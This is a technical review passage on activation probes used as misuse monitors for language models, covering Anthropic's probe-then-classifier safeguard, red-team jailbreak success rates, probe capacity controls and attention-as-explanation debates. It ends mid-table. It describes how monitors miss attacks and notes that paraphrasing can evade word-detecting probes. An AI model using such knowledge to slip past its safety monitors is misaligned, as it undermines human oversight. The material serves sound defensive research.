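Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. Its training labels were probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and counted an attack as successful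 if it produced a harmful response without ever being flagged.

When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The share rose when it read only every second or every fourth layer. Training with neither smoothing nor softmax weighting gave the worst result, adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The paper plots this comparison but doesn't give the values.

The combination also did better than a loss based on the highest score so far, which sends the training signal through a single position. A window of about 16 tokens worked best among sizes from 1 to 64. The researchers made these choices using the same test data, so the 1.4% may be slightly optimistic.

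The probe did better than a fine-tuned classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one based on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier, a difference that doesn't show up when the threshold is set on general conversations. The tests show that a better loss helps a linear probe, but they don't show that it makes a learned query unnecessary, because they didn't include an attention probe.

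Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. It also beat a combination of the two fine-tuned classifiers. The Haiku classifier's ranking of the attacks was closer to the smaller classifier's than to the probe's, so the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to miss different attacks. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

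In another setup, the probe ran on every input, and the Haiku classifier ran only when the probe's score was high. On this dataset, the two together missed fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

### What Anthropic deployed

The final system in the paper follows this two-stage design. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table compares this system with three others that the researchers built without probes. A serious vulnerability is an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

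| System | Relative computing cost | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

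The saving in computation is roughly eightfold compared with the two-classifier sequence, but the gain in robustness is much less certain. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. This interval includes the rates of all three other systems. The red-teamers also attacked the whole system, so their results do not measure the probe alone.

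The 0.05% refusal figure comes from what the paper calls a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment usually runs a system on live traffic without affecting users, so the figure may count queries that the system would have refused. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it only as a month of deployment. The summary's figure of about 1% extra computation is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, not a measurement from that month.

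*Constitutional Classifiers++* states that the system guards Sonnet 4.5, but its published abstracts differ. The abstract on the conference website calls the sequence without a probe, which has a 0.036% refusal rate, "production-grade" and presents the probes as exploration. The abstract in the proceedings describes the probe-based system, so that system may have been added late.

### A direct comparison with attention

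The closest comparison with learned weights comes from He and colleagues, who trained three probes on made-up questions about chemical weapons: Anthropic's probe, rolling attention, and their own alternative, which averages the eight highest window scores. They tested the probes on red-team attacks and harmless scientific texts. The table gives logarithmic AUROC in percent, without the extra penalty on uneven scores that they also tried.

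| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Linear, softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Linear, eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

The softmax-weighted probe leads rolling attention by 4 to 9 points, several times the variation between training runs. The eight-window probe's lead is smaller, and on Llama it is within that variation. Both linear probes learn without a query, so good results do not depend on Anthropic's exact loss.

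This is good evidence that a linear probe can match learned weights on such conversations, but the experiment needs to be repeated. Two of the researchers also worked on Anthropic's probe, and all the probes were trained with the same learning rate. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe did badly with settings tuned for larger probes, and rolling attention could have done badly here because the learning rate suited the linear probe better. The researchers also trained a plain attention probe, but its scores are not in the main text.

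The advantage disappears on shorter texts. He and colleagues also used the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, which average about 300 tokens by their count. Streaming probes did somewhat worse there than the best probe that processes the whole text before giving a score. Based on the reported margins, Anthropic's probe trailed by at most 2.5 points.

The choice of activations mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. For the eight-window probe with the extra penalty, reading the outputs of the feed-forward blocks instead of the usual summed activations raised the chemistry score by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma.

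## Do the gains come from the model's representations or from the probe's capacity?

An attention probe can beat a probe with a fixed pooling rule because the activations contain evidence that the fixed rule discards, or because the attention probe computes something that the language model did not. The first explanation is well supported for very long inputs, where changing only the pooling rule recovers most of the missed attacks. For texts of ordinary length, the question is still open. The most informative test would compare the two probes on the model's input embeddings, before any layer has processed the text, but apparently no one has published this comparison.

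### Three sources of a gain

The simplest source of the gains is access to token positions that a fixed rule dilutes or discards. The moving-average probe isolates this effect because it has the same training as the mean probe and differs only in pooling. On Gemini, it caught nearly all the long attacks that the mean probe missed, which extra capacity cannot explain, though it also raised many more false alarms.

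A more flexible probe can also compute functions that a linear probe cannot. For example, an attention head can multiply features together, and the hidden layers that Kramár and colleagues place before the heads can compute features that no single direction in the activations represents.

The third source of gains is training. Better optimisers or better-matched training texts can improve a probe without changing its form, as training on long inputs did for the attention probe on Gemini. In an image classification experiment, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* added a learned square matrix to a probe that averages activations and then applies a linear classifier, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one linear map, so the larger probe could not compute anything that the smaller one couldn't. Unless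 some other detail of the set-up changed, the 1.3-point gain came from training.

### Random labels as a measure of capacity

Researchers debated probe capacity in 2019 and 2020, mostly for probes that label single words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns the task itself. If the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task.

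Their control task keeps the same inputs and the same 45 possible tags, but assigns each distinct word a tag at random. If "cat" gets the tag for prepositions, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Nothing in English predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag and can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent layers. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings.

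| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear probe, the large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its small lead on the real task may come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

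A probe with low selectivity can still be useful. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8% even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned it for selectivity, compared with 91.0% for the best comparable probe without hidden layers. They conclude that some information about sentence structure may be in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract.

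### Does a better probe reveal more?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the advice to prefer simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_{\text{probe}}(T \mid R)$$

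$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A real probe's cross-entropy, $H_{\text{probe}}$, is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T) - H_{\text{probe}}$ is a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. If two labels are equally common, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A mean probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.40 bits about the label, and an attention probe with a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits raises the bound to 0.55 bits. On this view, the better probe always reveals more of the information in the representation, and learning a task is no different from finding its answer there.

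But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, by the same argument, the activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does if no two sentences produce identical activations. In that case the activations determine the sentence, so a probe with perfect accuracy would measure a fact about language and nothing about the model.

The argument also applies to pooling. Two different texts will almost never have the same average activation, so in principle even the average determines the text. An attention probe's lead over a mean probe therefore shows that the information is harder to extract from the average, not that averaging has destroyed it in this strict sense. Pimentel and colleagues recognise that ease of extraction may be what many researchers want to measure, and leave a precise definition to future work.

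The baselines are control functions, which replace each activation with something less informative. One of them substitutes a fixed vector for the word, which removes all context. On grammatical relations between words, BERT provided at most 12% more information than these word vectors. For parts of speech, it provided more in only five of eleven languages. In the other six the estimated gain was negative, although the true gain cannot be. The probes had failed to extract from BERT what they could extract from the word vectors, so the bounds depend on the probe and the amount of data even when researchers choose the best probe they can train.

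*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) selects the probes that give the tightest estimate of mutual information, yet acknowledges that its real subject is how the representation is organised, for example whether a few neurons or many hold the information.

### Description length counts the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from representations. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations, and they count the fewest bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The count includes whatever the receiver needs to reconstruct the probe. The message is shorter when the representations and labels are related in a regular way than when the probe must memorise the relation.

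One of their two methods, the online code, never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses that probe to compress the next block, after which both sides retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ classes, $S-1$ blocks ending at examples $t_2, \dots, t_S$ after the first $t_1$, and a probe $\theta_i$ trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length is

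$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

This is closely related to the area under a learning curve, so it suits the comparison of attention and mean probes. Suppose an attention probe learns slowly but ends up better:

| Texts labelled | Mean probe, bits per label | Total | Attention probe, bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
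| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.80 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 0.45 | 240 | 0.50 | 280 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.40 | 480 | 0.30 | 460 |

With 1,000 texts, the attention probe's code is only slightly shorter than the mean probe's, even though its final loss is a quarter lower. With 400 texts, the mean probe has the shorter code. Description length therefore depends on the amount of data, and researchers should report how it changes as the data grow.

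The other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. For a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's word embeddings, the code was 163 kilobits long for parts of speech and 267 for the control task's random tags, which suggests that the embeddings encode parts of speech better. Accuracy alone would suggest the opposite, since the probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the method kept 33 and 49 for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for the control task.

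Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy favoured the control task in eight of them, while description length did so in none. This gives description length an advantage for comparing probes of different forms.

### What a control task can miss

The original control task is based on the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which probes the model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This small gap made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the random tags from any representation it is given.

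Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection. Subtracting their linear probe's selectivity from its accuracy on the linguistic task gives control accuracies of 75.7% on an untrained version of ELMo, 71.2% on the first trained layer and 65.2% on the second. The probe had the same form each time, so the 10-point range comes from how easily it can identify the word from each layer.

Pimentel and colleagues object for a different reason. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag for a new word, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. This objection is weaker for pooling, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognised a dangerous request cares whether the probe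 has merely learned a list of words.

A probe can also pass a control and still rely on a shortcut. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They averaged its activations over tokens and trained linear probes to estimate how much of the task remained. The probe on the first layer of the language part reached an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Larger probes on the same layer did far better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

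Yet the linear probe's estimate barely changed when the instruction named a different object, such as an apple instead of a pear, while the robot kept working on the original one. The probe had probably relied on the images alone. Shuffling every label is unlikely to have exposed this. No probe can predict shuffled labels on new examples, so the gap between real and shuffled scores on held-out data mostly reflects how good the real score is. Bhardwaj and colleagues fixed the problem by including examples with changed instructions in the training data, but the resulting probe, on a later layer, had an $R^2$ of only 0.33.

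### One word anywhere in a text

Control tasks for single words don't test pooling, because the probe receives one word at a time and doesn't have to locate the relevant one. An attention probe also learns how to weight token positions, and the original form of selectivity doesn't measure this added capacity.

Suppose requests for help with cyberattacks often contain the word "exploit". Before the first layer, that word has the same embedding in every text. The model learned this embedding in training, but it contains nothing the model has computed about the current text. To pick out the word, the probe's query only needs to score this embedding well above the others. If "exploit" has a query score of 10 and every other token has 0, the word gets 99.6% of the attention weight in a 100-token text, wherever it occurs. Under mean pooling it gets 1%, or $1/n$ in a text of $n$ tokens.

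Increasing the value score for "exploit" wouldn't solve the mean probe's problem, because it would also amplify the other tokens' scores. Suppose the value score is 3 for "exploit", and the other tokens' scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The word then raises the mean by 0.03, but chance variation among the other 99 tokens moves it by about 0.1, so the mean probe hardly detects the word. The attention head detects it easily because its output rises by nearly 3.

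So an attention probe could far outperform a fixed-aggregation probe even on vectors that the model's layers have not processed. A keyword filter would find the same texts. The problem is worse when the keyword and the label are correlated only in the training data, because the probe will then also flag an advertisement that urges readers to "exploit" a discount.

EleutherAI's single-head attention probe attends to gender-related words on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies. Words such as "she" already have distinct input embeddings, so if they predict the label, the probe may need little else from the model. EleutherAI did not train probes on input embeddings or on an untrained model, so we can't tell from its results whether the probe only detects these words or also uses information the layers compute.

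Hidden layers before the pooling step can detect words too. A ReLU unit can output a positive number for "exploit" and zero for every other token. The average over the text is still $1/n$ of that number, but the other tokens add no noise, and a large output weight can restore the signal if the texts have similar lengths. So a probe with hidden layers and a learned query needs to be compared with a probe that has the same layers and a plain mean.

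### The case for the query

The objection from capacity is easy to overstate, because one query adds only $d$ parameters. A linear probe already uses that many to score tokens, and few researchers argue that it learns the task by itself. The query is also linear, so it ranks tokens along one direction and cannot compute new features to choose among them. If it reliably picks out the sentence that contains a harmful request, the model's activations for those tokens must already differ from the rest along that direction.

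Probes with fixed aggregation rules can also work by detecting words. Taking the maximum over positions finds a distinctive word as easily as an attention head does, and a mean probe on input embeddings classifies text by word frequencies, which can do very well on topics. The embedding control should therefore be run for every probe.

There is also direct evidence that changing the weights on token positions can help without adding parameters, since the softmax probe did as well as the attention probe on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes texts.

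Parameter counts do not settle whether the gains come from the model's representations or the probe's capacity. An attention head can select a different token in each text, so a longer text gives it more chances to find one that fits a training label by accident, whereas a mean probe has only one vector per text. The query does need a linear feature in the activations, but a word's identity is already a linear feature before the first layer, so the answer depends on which features the query uses.

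### What a few hundred parameters bought in vision

Image classifiers provide the cleanest published comparison of parameters and accuracy. *Attention, Please!* tested probes on MAE, a frozen vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The probes assigned each image to one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. MAE divides an image into patches, which serve as its tokens, and each patch has a 768-coordinate activation. The parameter counts in the table follow from that width and exclude the final classifier, which has about 769,000 parameters.

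| Pooling | Added parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 66.7% |
| Mean with a value matrix | 589,824 | 68.0% |
| One query | 768 | 71.7% |
| Twelve queries | 9,216 | 72.1% |
| Twelve queries with a value matrix | 599,040 | 75.1% |

Adding a single query gained 5.0 points with 768 extra parameters, while adding the value matrix to the mean probe gained only 1.3 points with 768 times as many. The probe's size therefore does not explain the gain from one query, although its nonlinear form might.

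The value matrix helps more with twelve queries because each query in this design produces only 64 of the pooled vector's 768 coordinates. Without the matrix, a query can draw on only the same 64 coordinates of each patch, so much of the information in the patch is lost. With the matrix, it can use any 64 linear combinations of all 768.

The researchers also shrank the pooled vector, which makes the classifier smaller. With 48 queries and just over 200,000 parameters in total, their probe reached 70.3%. Standard linear probing, which reads a special summary token on this model, reached 67.7% with almost four times as many parameters.

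How much the probe gained depended strongly on how the model had been trained:

| Vision model | Linear probing | Attention with 32 or more queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| iBOT | 78.7% | 79.2% | 0.5 |
| BEiTv2 | 79.0% | 81.7% | 2.7 |
| MAE | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| SimMIM | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
| DiT | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |

DINO is trained to summarize the whole image well, MAE and SimMIM to reconstruct patches, and DiT to generate images. If the probe's capacity alone produced the gain, the gain should not depend so much on which model supplied the activations. The extra room for improvement that weak baselines leave cannot fully explain the differences, because BEiTv2 gained five times as much as iBOT from nearly the same baseline.

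In another test, the researchers replaced one query's weights in trained probes with equal weights on all patches. Accuracy fell most when the query had concentrated on the labelled object. This suggests that the probes gained from reading the right patches, although switching off part of a trained probe can exaggerate that part's importance because the other parts can't adjust.

These results are good evidence for access, but they don't carry over directly to text classifiers, which often have two classes and far fewer training examples than ImageNet. The comparison also included only trained vision models, so it doesn't measure how well the same queries would do on an untrained one.

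### Input embeddings and untrained models

Voita and Titov ran both controls on a probe with learned pooling. The probe followed the design of Tenney and colleagues, so its input was short spans rather than whole texts. They compared three inputs from ELMo: the word embeddings, the first layer of the trained model, and the same layer with random weights above the trained embeddings. The lengths are for the online code, in kilobits.

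| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer | Code length: embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 92.3% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Coreference | 89.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Phrase types | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

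The probe reaches 95.0% accuracy on named entities using the trained layer, but it comes within 2.7 points of that using context-free embeddings, so the high score is not strong evidence by itself that the trained layer recognises named entities. On semantic roles (who did what to whom), the trained layer adds 10.8 points over the embeddings. The random layer also beats the embeddings on every task, because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words. The untrained model is therefore the stricter control for tasks that depend on combinations of words.

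The experiment lacks a mean-pooled version of the probe, so it cannot show how much of the gain from learned weights survives either control. A comparison for whole texts needs four scores, one for each probe on each kind of input:

$$\Delta_{\text{layer}} = A_{\text{attention}}^{\text{layer}} - A_{\text{mean}}^{\text{layer}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{embedding}} = A_{\text{attention}}^{\text{embedding}} - A_{\text{mean}}^{\text{embedding}}$$

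If the attention probe beats the mean probe at a middle layer but not on the embeddings, the query is using something that the layers computed. A lead on the embeddings is harder to interpret, because it shows that word detection can help on this task, but the query might still use better evidence at the middle layer. The lead could also shrink between the embeddings and the middle layer because the model's own attention spreads evidence to other positions, which helps the mean probe. Comparing the attention probe's absolute scores is useful here, because if it scores nearly as well on the embeddings as at the middle layer, the task hardly needs what the layers compute.

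A researcher can settle what this comparison leaves open by adding "exploit" to harmless sentences, or replacing it with a paraphrase in real requests, and checking which probes' outputs change.

### Random labels for whole texts

A control task for pooling needs labels that a probe can learn to predict on new texts. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out texts, so every probe looks equally selective. Such labels test only how well a probe can fit its training set, and a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates can usually fit any labels on 4,097 texts.

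Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to follow twelve concepts through the training of two language models. When a task concerns pairs or triples of tokens, they assign the control's random labels to whole pairs or triples instead of single tokens, so that the control covers what the probe could memorise.

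For pooling, a researcher could draw a few hundred words, give each a random label, and select texts that contain exactly one of them, labeling each text with its word's label. A probe succeeds by finding the word anywhere in the text and remembering its label, which is the ability in question. The difference between attention and mean probes on this task would show how much the query adds to a probe's capacity to detect words. The objection in *Probing via Prompting* implies that researchers would have to repeat the test at each layer, because word identity is easier to extract from some layers than from others.

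Other recurring properties need their own controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's written reasoning to predict which will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relation between states and labels.

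All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher with real labels than with the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. The same method would work for whole texts if researchers shuffled labels among texts of similar length from the same source. If one source contains more positive texts than another, an attention probe that only recognises GPT-4o's writing habits would keep its score after this shuffling.

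*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. This holds only for random controls. Real input embeddings are not random and keep the identity of every word, so the embedding test measures something that neither kind of randomisation does.

### Freezing one vector at a time

A researcher can separate access from the other sources of gain by first training a mean probe and keeping its weight vector $w$. The researcher then trains an attention probe with its value vector $v$ fixed at $w$, so that only the query, a bias and an overall scale are learned. The query starts at zero, which makes the probe initially identical to the mean probe. Each token is still scored with $w$ during training, so any gain comes from changing how much weight each token gets. If the AUROC is 0.90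 for the mean probe, 0.93 for the attention probe with $v$ fixed and 0.94 for the full attention probe, then the learned attention weights account for 0.03 of the gain and training the value vector accounts for the other 0.01.

A poor result would be less conclusive, because a vector trained only on averages may score single tokens badly. Cunningham and colleagues needed a very strong penalty on large weights to make such scores usable. The query can also still learn to pick out particular words, so the embedding control should be applied to the frozen probe as well.

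Freezing the query instead deals with differences in training. The researcher learns the query $q$ on one half of the texts, uses it to compute a weighted average for each text in the other half, and fits a linear probe to those averages. A mean probe fitted to plain averages of the same texts then has the same number of parameters in its final step and the same convex optimisation problem, so the two probes differ only in how they weight the tokens.

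### Which tests researchers have run

| Test | Source of gain it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight vector, different fixed pooling | Access | Run on Gemini with the moving average |
| Reweighting without extra parameters | Capacity of a separate query | Run on high-stakes texts with the softmax probe |
| Input embeddings and untrained model | Word detection | Run by Voita and Titov for spans, without a mean probe |
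| Random labels that recur across texts | Memorisation | Run for words and reasoning positions |
| Frozen value vector, learned query | Access | No published result apparent |
| Hidden layers with a plain mean | New functions | Run by Kramár and colleagues on long inputs |
| Learning curves | Effort and training data | Run on high-stakes texts |

Kramár and colleagues report that MultiMax generalises better to long inputs than one of their Gemini baselines, a probe that passes each activation through hidden layers and then averages the results. Both probes have hidden layers, so the layers alone do not solve the long-input problem. The equivalent comparison is still missing for texts of ordinary length.

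The learning curves of McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a query needs extra data, but they do not show what the query detects. A query that detects particular words could have the same curve as one that detects harmful requests.

### Who needs the answer

The operator of a misuse monitor often doesn't need to know whether the gains come from the model's representations or the probe's capacity. The operator needs to know how many attacks the probe misses, how many harmless users it flags and how much it costs to run, measured on texts like those it will be used on. A query that has learned a list of suspicious words is still useful if the probe does well on paraphrased attacks and harmless security questions.

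The source of a gain matters in practice when it helps predict where a probe will fail. An attacker can avoid a telltale word more easily than change the meaning of a request, so an operator has reason to test paraphrases regardless of the probe's AUROC. If better training explains the attention probe's lead, a mean probe, which needs less compute, may do just as well after some tuning.

An interpretability researcher might instead claim that a model recognises harmful intent by its twentieth layer. A high score from an attention probe does not support this claim if the same probe scores nearly as well on the embeddings. This problem especially affects comparisons between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the first layer of ELMo gave higher accuracy on parts of speech, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that probes on the first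 layer relied more on recognising individual words. Attention probes could mislead in the same way on whole texts, with early layers scoring well because a query can still find the right word there.

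## Can the learned weights be read as explanations?

An attention probe's weights and value scores together account exactly for its decision, but the weights alone do not explain it. People who see a heatmap of the weights may conclude that the highlighted positions decided the probe's output, that the information about the label is located there, or that the language model itself uses this information. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and evidence for the last two is scarce.

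### What each position contributes

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its value score, so a token can have a large weight and contribute nothing. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and value scores of 0, 6 and −1, the output is 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

| Token | Attention weight | Value score | Contribution | Output without this position |
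|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.75 |

A heatmap of the weights would highlight token 1, which adds nothing to the sum. Token 2 has the smallest weight, yet it alone makes the output positive.

Token 1 still matters, as the last column shows. If we remove its position and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the output rises from 0.4 to 1.33, because token 1 had been holding the average near zero. In general, removing position $j$ lowers the output by

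$$S - S_{-j} = \frac{a_j\,(v \cdot x_j - S)}{1 - a_j}$$

A position has a large effect when it has a large weight and a value score far from the current output.

Contributions also depend on where zero lies on the scale of value scores. If we add 1 to every value score and subtract 1 from the bias, every output stays the same, but the three contributions become 0.7, 0.7 and 0. This can happen in practice when a researcher subtracts the average activation from every token. The attention weights don't change, because all query scores shift equally, but all value scores shift too. Including the bias $b$ and the alarm threshold $t$ removes the ambiguity:

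$$c_j = a_j\,(v \cdot x_j + b - t)$$

These adjusted contributions add up to the amount by which the text's score exceeds the threshold. Adding a constant to every value score and subtracting it from the bias doesn't change them.

With several heads, averaging the weights can hide opposing contributions. In the earlier two-head example, the first and third tokens each have an average weight of about 0.41, but the first contributes −1.52 in total and the third contributes 2.13.

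Kramár and colleagues place hidden layers before the heads. These layers process each token separately, so the tokens' contributions still sum exactly to each head's output, but the value vector no longer defines a direction in the model's activation space. The same change to an activation can raise one token's score and lower another's, so a researcher has no single direction to compare with other directions or add to the model's activations. If a nonlinear layer comes after pooling, as in the span probes of Tenney and colleagues, the contributions no longer sum to the output.

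Probes that take maxima are easier to audit. Rolling attention with ten heads and ten-token windows bases its score on at most 100 positions, even in a prompt of a million tokens.

### Different weights, same output

If all the value scores in a text are equal, any set of weights gives the same output. Even when the scores differ, many sets of weights can give the same output. In the three-token example, the weights 0, 0.2 and 0.8 also give an output of 0.4, although the token that previously had the most weight now has none.

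Requiring the weights to sum to 1 and produce the given output imposes only two constraints, so in a text of 179 tokens, up to 177 weights can vary independently within limits. This freedom was central to a 2019 dispute about text classifiers with attention layers.

### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The vector at each word could therefore contain information from the whole text. An attention layer pooled these vectors and, unlike a probe on a frozen model, was trained together with the network below it.

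They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in the word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was the change in output after deleting the word and rerunning the classifier. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

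They also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately, like a probe with a hidden layer before its head. The table gives the average correlation between attention and gradients, with both values shown where the two classes differ.

| Task | LSTM | Each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
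| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81 |

The correlations in the last column are higher partly because a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor when the network processes each word separately and the weights are held fixed. But the deletion test, which does not hold the weights fixed, also gave correlations about 0.375 higher on average for the simpler network.

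Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained classifiers. In one negative film review, the highest weight was on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

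### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained classifier computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

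They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by replacing the learned weights with uniform ones. They compared F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged texts that are truly positive. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but barely changed on two news tasks (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped the news tasks because weights that a classifier doesn't need are a poor test of whether attention explains its success.

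They next trained eight classifiers with different random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on single-sentence sentiment, but on the diabetes task they varied widely for records without the diagnosis. This may be because a few words can establish that a patient has diabetes, while no particular part of a record shows its absence. Misuse probes could behave similarly, with more consistent weights on attacks than on harmless texts.

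To find alternatives that a real model could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second classifier to match the first one's predictions while using different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \cdot \text{difference in attention weights}$$

A larger $\lambda$ rewards greater differences in the weights. On film reviews, one such classifier matched the original's probabilities to within 0.014 on average and had an F1 score of 0.906. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a measure that runs from 0 to 0.693. Substantially different weights were therefore still possible under the stricter test, though Jain and Wallace's method had made them seem easier to find than they were.

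In their last experiment, they gave fixed weights to a small network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
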